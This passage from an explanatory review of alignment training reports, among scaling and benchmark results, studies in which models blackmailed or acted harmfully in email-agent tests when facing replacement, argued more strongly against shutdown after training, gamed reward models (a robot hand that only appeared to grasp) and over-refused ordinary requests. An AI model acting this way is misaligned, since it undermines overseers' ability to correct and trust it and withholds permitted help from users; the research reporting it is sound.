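Anthropic found a milder form of this problem in its own products. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained after changing its methods.

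### Training on the reasons for a behaviour

One change was to train on explanations as well as actions. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined to do something unethical. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on three similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

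A less similar dataset, in which a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, worked even better for its size. Three million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of the invented dilemmas, and also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

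Giving a model reasons can help because examples alone don't specify what it should learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that many goals fit the same examples, but here the developers could choose between the goals in advance.

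Li, Wichers and colleagues then trained models on documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, and afterwards fine-tuned them on conversations. In email-agent tests like Anthropic's, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much, although Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it had enough fine-tuning data that included reasoning. The benefit of combining the two may help explain OpenAI's negative result, because its models had no alignment training after the documents. This explanation is a guess, since the models and documents also differed.

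de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on something much simpler. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%.

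However, adding an irrelevant sentence about the question being part of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Perhaps any fixed opening acts as a cue associated with the training examples and their format. Stating the rule worked best, but much of the improvement did not depend on the rule's meaning. The method also works for traits developers would not want. Training on answers that explained why the model's continued operation mattered made it argue more strongly, in new situations, against being shut down.

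Aligned behaviour that generalises well may still not survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, though this training also rewarded harmless behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy took models trained on conversations from Li, Wichers and colleagues, and found that benign fine-tuning could erase the aligned behaviour while leaving the models' capabilities intact. The behaviour survived better in models that had been trained on the documents first, or whose alignment training had included some of their own ordinary answers.

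## Observations of released models before and after alignment training

A developer can run the same tests on an assistant and on the base model it was trained from. OpenAI and Anthropic published several such comparisons in 2022 and 2023. The models are long out of date, but people on both sides of the argument about the alignment tax still cite the comparisons. Outside researchers have since made similar ones with open models, whose base versions anyone can download.

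### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

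InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and about code unevenly. Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote most of the story in English. About half the time, GPT-3 answered a question about what a list in a program was for. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably, though its published answer to this one wasn't quite right.

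RLHF also lowered several of GPT-3's benchmark scores. The table gives results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
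| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

SFT alone had already lowered three of these scores, so human feedback wasn't the only cause. To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting such text relative to raising the reward. They used eight pretraining passages for every sampled answer. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When they raised β to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the reading scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty measures drift only on answers to the training prompts, while pretraining text covers far more subjects.

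The repair was much less complete without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT only 15.2. Answer format may account for some of the gap. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". An assistant that writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only 3 of its 12 words match the expected answer, so a simple word-overlap score would be about 40%.

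### A tax on small models and a bonus on large ones

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports Anthropic's results for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic replaced the usual supervised stage with light training that imitates the effect of a fixed prompt, so its comparison isolates the effect of human feedback better than OpenAI's does.

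RLHF lowered the average zero-shot score on seven benchmarks for the small models and raised it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic put the threshold at about 10 billion. But when the prompts contained worked examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF, so a few examples could also produce most of the zero-shot gain.

Programming results followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues took models fine-tuned on Python and trained them with RLHF on ordinary conversations containing almost no code. The small models got worse at programming and the large ones got better. The largest model improved at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. In Yue and colleagues' study of RLVR, by contrast, the trained models lost their lead over the base model as attempts increased. But Bai and colleagues' code model without RLHF did slightly better than the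 RLHF version when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

The experiment's setup may partly explain the dividing line between large and small models. Anthropic had collected its feedback mostly on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited the large models best. The multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

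### GPT-4's exams and its confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. Both models saw worked examples before answering. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, with gains on some exams and losses on others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. RLHF greatly improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained the test's questions.

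Alignment training can change many of a model's answers while leaving its average score almost the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, question by question. On language questions, 8.6% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers went from right to wrong, and 8.3% went from wrong to right. Losses on logic questions fell from 10.9% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 4.6% in the largest, but losses on culture questions were higher in the largest model (15.2%) than in the smallest (11.7%).

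Post-training also worsened GPT-4's *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. The base model came close to this on multiple-choice questions, and the finished model was significantly worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model could lower its prediction loss by becoming more or less confident overall, pretraining would push it to do so, but a reward for right or pleasing answers does not create this pressure.

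Researchers disagree about which stage of alignment training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised training restored the calibration of a small Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning had harmed it. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF added little further harm. Several passes through synthetic answers had already made its models overconfident before RLHF, which left less calibration for RLHF to harm. The quality and length of the supervised stage may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

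### Abilities that require unpredictability

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks that require unpredictable answers, unlike exams, which reward one right answer. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Instruct versions and with three stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin.

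In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the likeliest one. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time:

| Rounds won by the model | Base | Tülu after SFT | Tülu after DPO | Full Tülu | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 67% | 41% | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| 70 billion parameters | 76% | 53% | 35% | 33% | 31% |

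SFT caused more than half of Tülu's loss at both sizes, and DPO caused most of the rest. The final stage, RLVR, made little difference. None of these models went through RLHF in the strict sense, so the result is evidence about alignment training in general.

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest with human judges, who found the base models' poems the most original and tended to find the aligned models' poems more pleasant. Losing the ability to pick random numbers matters little by itself, since any programming language can generate them. But predictability would be a more serious weakness in an agent that negotiates on its user's behalf.

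Alignment training may partly bring out a base model's existing tendency to converge on a few answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B and grouped them by shared wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 3.6, and the paper attributes the whole difference to alignment. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models also converge on a few preferred answers when the prompt enforces an answer format. The base models' preference for the number 7 fits this explanation.

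### Reasoning lost to safety training

The largest recent losses come from training models to refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason at length, and trained it on 1,000 refusals. In one version, a short fixed thought preceded each refusal. In the other, the refusals followed long reasoning:

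| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason at length. They may have taught it to stop thinking early regardless of the question. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the results for their other models support this less clearly. With reasoned refusals, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on graduate science questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer.

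They used only supervised fine-tuning on refusals, so the experiment does not measure how much RLHF reduces performance. DeepSeek describes the last training stage of its R1 model as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Developers have several other ways to limit losses in performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models, which combines the weights of several versions, worked best in that study, though a small loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

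Newer safety methods can be applied with little loss on ordinary benchmarks. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested one on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, and no other score changed by more than 4. However, none of its five benchmarks requires long reasoning, which is where Huang and colleagues found losses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of such losses measure different things and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

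### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argued that an alignment method can make an AI system more capable, whereas alignment researchers had long expected a safe system to cost more, or do less, than an unsafe one. Its main example was RLHF. GPT-4 was far more useful than its base model. Every leading laboratory had adopted RLHF, including some that AE Studio thought hardly cared about alignment. AE Studio argued that the laboratories adopted it because they could not compete without it.

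Wide adoption is good evidence that RLHF makes a better product, but a product can become more useful without the model becoming more capable. RLHF left GPT-4's exam average almost unchanged. A model can also become more useful while its benchmark scores fall, because customers often want help with tasks that benchmarks don't test. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. RLHF can help customers a lot by making an existing ability easier to use, even if it adds no new ones.

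A reader of AE Studio's essay objected that the people who compare answers in RLHF reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the gains come from rewarding helpfulness. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the reader expected capabilities to stay the same or improve, since refusals are a common complaint. AE Studio replied that RLHF changes far more than whether a model refuses. That is true, but it doesn't show that training for harmlessness adds at least as much capability as it removes.

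Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports support the objection. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse for those trained only on harmlessness. One of their early assistants was hard to provoke into harmful answers but not very helpful, probably because a bare refusal scored well on harmful prompts. They partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, and OpenAI had to train it to stop refusing such requests.

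Another reader pointed out that "alignment tax" can also mean the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI compared with a dangerous one. Alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave the dangerous system easier to build. AE Studio accepted this and argued only that a technique improving both safety and capability would be especially valuable, because competing companies would adopt it anyway.

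Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, doubted that RLHF mattered so much even commercially. In an online debate after ChatGPT's release, he argued that imitation works nearly as well and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. He had seen only modest differences between one of OpenAI's supervised models and its RLHF successor. His opponent replied that the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to show what happens without RLHF, but he was guessing how Microsoft had trained it. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised model 73% of the time, which suggests a larger difference than Christiano described. However, they were judging which answers they liked, and LIMA later did well in similar comparisons after supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

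### Why these comparisons cannot isolate RLHF

Comparing models before and after alignment training is harder when developers keep their training methods secret, as they often do. OpenAI said that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but disclosed little about the data or method. The feedback was not purely human, because part of GPT-4's reward came from other copies of GPT-4 that checked answers against written rules. OpenAI had also put some training problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into the pretraining data, so the model had already trained on problems from that benchmark before alignment training began.

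The choice of prompt also complicates comparisons, because base and chat models work best with different formats. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompts were enclosed in chat markers. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), however, Gemma 2 2B's validity score rose from 0.29 with plain prompts to 0.58 with its own chat format. Using the same format for both models can therefore put one at a disadvantage, while using different formats means the models differ in prompt as well as training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests both models in both formats, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of training but still treats all of post-training as one step.

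Some benchmarks also measure a model's preference for certain words. When Bai and colleagues gave their models sentences such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the other models to continue with a gendered word. So few gendered continuations remained that noise would have dominated any measure of gender bias. Training can also raise a score just by teaching the model the answer format, as Kung and Peng found for instruction tuning.

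Tülu 3 comes closest to solving these problems because its developers released a model after each training stage, so outsiders can test them all. Testing RLHF in the same way would require the models from immediately before and after training against a human-preference reward model, with each model given prompts that suit it.

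## Measurements of how far data and human feedback scale

Whether data plus RLHF could lead to AGI depends partly on how much models keep improving with more human text and feedback. Researchers have varied the amount of feedback, the size of the models and the supply of text, and measured how quickly the gains shrink. These experiments are needed because comparing a model before and after one round of RLHF doesn't show what ten times as much feedback would do.

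### Over-optimising a learned reward

If training pushes a language model too hard towards a high reward-model score, the true quality of its answers can fall while the score keeps rising. This is called *reward over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project stood in for the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used them to train and validate smaller reward models, the *proxies*. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves:

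best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives:

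| Answers sampled per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of 6. A reward model with half the β would double the peak score to 2, but reaching it would take 24 million answers per prompt instead of 150.

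In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 1,000, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but this one also shows that the gold model's scores are imperfect. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, so it can't show how well those labels match what people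 want.

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd · log k to the final score. Going from 1 round to 10 would then help as much as going from 10 to 100. They did not test this prediction, which assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

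DPO over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

### What more feedback buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and the best of n such draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The limit on the average gain in quality is therefore approximately

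σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(pM) } )

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Extra comparisons are useless if K is too small, and a larger K is useless without more comparisons.

√(log M) grows very slowly. It rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

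Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The experiment therefore rules out growth as fast as √M or M but hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers, but did not train a language model on the rewards or use human labels. The theory also omits generalisation from one answer to similar ones, which is the main reason for training a reward model, so the good fit is not strong evidence that the theory's explanation is right.

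In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train language models of 9 to 200 billion parameters, with reward models in the same size range. After supervised fine-tuning, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. RLHF with a reward model of the same size raised this to 52.3% when the model wrote four answers per prompt. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5%, and sixteen answers per prompt added only another 0.1 points. On a test of open-ended chat, training with the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences.

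More training prompts didn't help much either. The reward rose steadily during training on more than 200,000 prompts, but most of the improvement on mathematics and programming tests came early. The reward models kept improving with more data, especially when the data covered more questions rather than more answers to the same questions.

Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With their 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model. These results don't prove that feedback stops working at scale, because a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. Hou and colleagues' reward models also learned from labels for correct answers, so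 their study doesn't test human preferences alone. They concluded that RLHF, as then practised, scales much less efficiently than pretraining.

### Karpathy's comparison with Go

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL* that the problem with RLHF is the kind of reward it uses. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing games with a reward for winning, and eventually beat the best human players. To train it with RLHF, a developer would show people pairs of board positions, ask which they preferred, and train a reward model on perhaps 100,000 of their choices. Karpathy called such a reward model "just a vibe check".

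Karpathy saw two faults in this. Positions that look good to people may still lose, and the program would soon find odd positions that the reward model overrates by accident. To illustrate the second fault in language models, he described an assistant that answers many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it highly. Developers therefore have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

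Gao and colleagues' curves support Karpathy's point about answers that the reward model overrates, though larger reward models and new comparisons can delay the decline. The other fault is harder to fix, because even a perfect model of the annotators' preferences would favour board positions that look good to them, and collecting more choices from the same people would not change that. But the Go example is a thought experiment, and Karpathy still considered RLHF useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing it. RLVR has since given language models a reward closer to AlphaGo's, but only for tasks whose answers can be checked.

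### Judges weaker than the model

When people judge work that is better than they could produce themselves, they may reward whatever looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

A reward model can be much smaller than the language model it trains. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 12 million parameters improved a language model with 6 billion before over-optimisation set in, but it had learned from the labels of a 6-billion-parameter judge. Improving a model is harder when the labels themselves come from a weaker judge.

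Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested that case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers brought it close to GPT-3.5's level, but it still did worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do.

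These results show that a model can learn more than its supervisor knows when pretraining has already taught it most of the task. They are weaker evidence about superhuman work, because GPT-4's pretraining text contained many human examples of the tested skills, and no such text exists for skills that people lack.

### The stock of human text

Pretraining could also run short of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already allows for training on the same text several times. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. A training run on 50 trillion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for current models, would use a sixth of the central estimate.

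The date when training text runs out depends heavily on how developers train. They often use more text than is optimal for a model's size, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the optimal ratio of text to model size, but only until 2025 at a hundred times. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but they revised that forecast after later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, and that models can learn from the same text more than once.

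Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers ran out of new text, they could keep training larger models on the same text, with gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off. Their estimate excludes private messages, images and video.

### Repeated and rewritten text

Training text can be reused more than the preference comparisons in Gao and colleagues' test. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that training on the same text about four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, and that further passes help until about the fortieth.

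Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly by training small models on either repeated or fresh text. On a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This comes to 5 or 6 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300. When the amount of text was fixed, larger models tolerated less repetition. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, which is a bad sign for a developer who wants to make up for scarce text with a bigger model.

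Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the model worse. They fixed this with *weight decay*, which penalises large weights, at up to 30 times the usual strength, then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By their estimate, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss as the best combination. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%.

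Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. If developers increase model size and data together, fourfold computation requires about twice as much text, so a fivefold saving in data would cover only a little over two years of growth. This assumes that a result from 200 million tokens also holds for trillions, as their extrapolations suggest.

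Developers can also have a model write new text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on ordinary web pages, rewritten web pages, model-written textbooks and mixtures of these. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than ordinary ones, and textbooks alone were clearly worse, so synthetic text helped only when mixed with human text. Some researchers fear *model collapse*, in which models trained on model-written text lose variety and quality. Kang and colleagues saw signs of it with the textbook mixtures but not with rewritten pages, though they tested only one generation of synthetic data.

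Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, returned to the 200-million-token problem and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times. The rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times the original data, but the benefit had nearly stopped growing by 32 rewrites. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting model-written reasoning between them raised the figure to 1.80. Llama 3.1 was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from that text, though the researchers argue that this can't explain all of it.

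### Whether data shortages are decisive

Text runs short partly because current methods learn little from each example (poor *sample efficiency*). *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more data.

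Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. The research organisation still expects AI systems that do AI research to improve their own software faster and faster. Its main reason is that these systems would not be limited to today's methods and could look for a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, which the human brain proves is possible.

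Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks would also work in the outside world, which sceptics doubt. Its reason is that learning algorithms transfer well, even though the networks they train do not. The algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. A sufficiently efficient algorithm could learn each job from about 300 years of recorded experience, which 1,000 workers could supply in four months.

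Forethought takes two other shortages more seriously. Developers now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but this stops working once models surpass the experts. New research techniques also lack the millions of explanations and code examples from which models learned the old ones. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay makes them 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step still takes half as long as the one before.

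This conclusion depends on the delay lengthening each step by the same factor. If better data became harder to make at each level, so that successive steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought also acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far, and that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

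The sceptics Transformer interviewed focus on that earlier stage. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argued that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten, and that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said a shortage of human experts limits the work. For one project, the company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire.

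The two sides disagree mostly about how long the missing advances will take. According to Transformer, both broadly agree that AGI requires new discoveries, so even the optimists do not predict that current methods would reach it with just more human text and preference comparisons.

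## What developers added to data and human feedback after 2022

After InstructGPT, developers stopped relying on human text and human feedback alone. They rewarded models for answers that a program had checked, let them reason for longer, and gave them tools and ways to remember earlier steps of a task. Some of these additions have been tested with little else changed, so it is possible to estimate how much each of those contributed.

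### Reinforcement learning without human preferences

The best public evidence about RLVR in a large model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no example answers and no reward model. A fixed prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, or code that passed its tests, and added a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. GRPO then made the better attempts more likely.

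The model made about 5.3 million attempts during the run, roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's RLHF stage. The KL penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point, because its coefficient β was only 0.001 and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps.

On AIME 2024, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although this training included no examples of how to do so.

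The size of the gain depends on the baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, compares R1-Zero's score with DeepSeek V3's, which was about 40% on the same exam. Human feedback may have reached R1-Zero indirectly. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, the base model's pretraining text could have included outputs from OpenAI's models, which had been through RLHF. DeepSeek has not published that text, but its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

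R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in stages, and tested it after each one:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science | Instruction following | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
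| R1 after SFT on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| After SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with checked and preference rewards (final R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Only the last stage used preference rewards. It raised the chat scores by 25 and 17 points and the mathematics score by less than 2. R1-Zero, which had no preference training, had the best score on graduate science. The extra stages also helped only a little with unfamiliar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of visual puzzles, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15%.

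Even the improvement in chat may look larger than it was. Both chat tests use language models as judges, and DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments made with Arena-Hard's prompt format, so part of the final model's training resembled one of the tests.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

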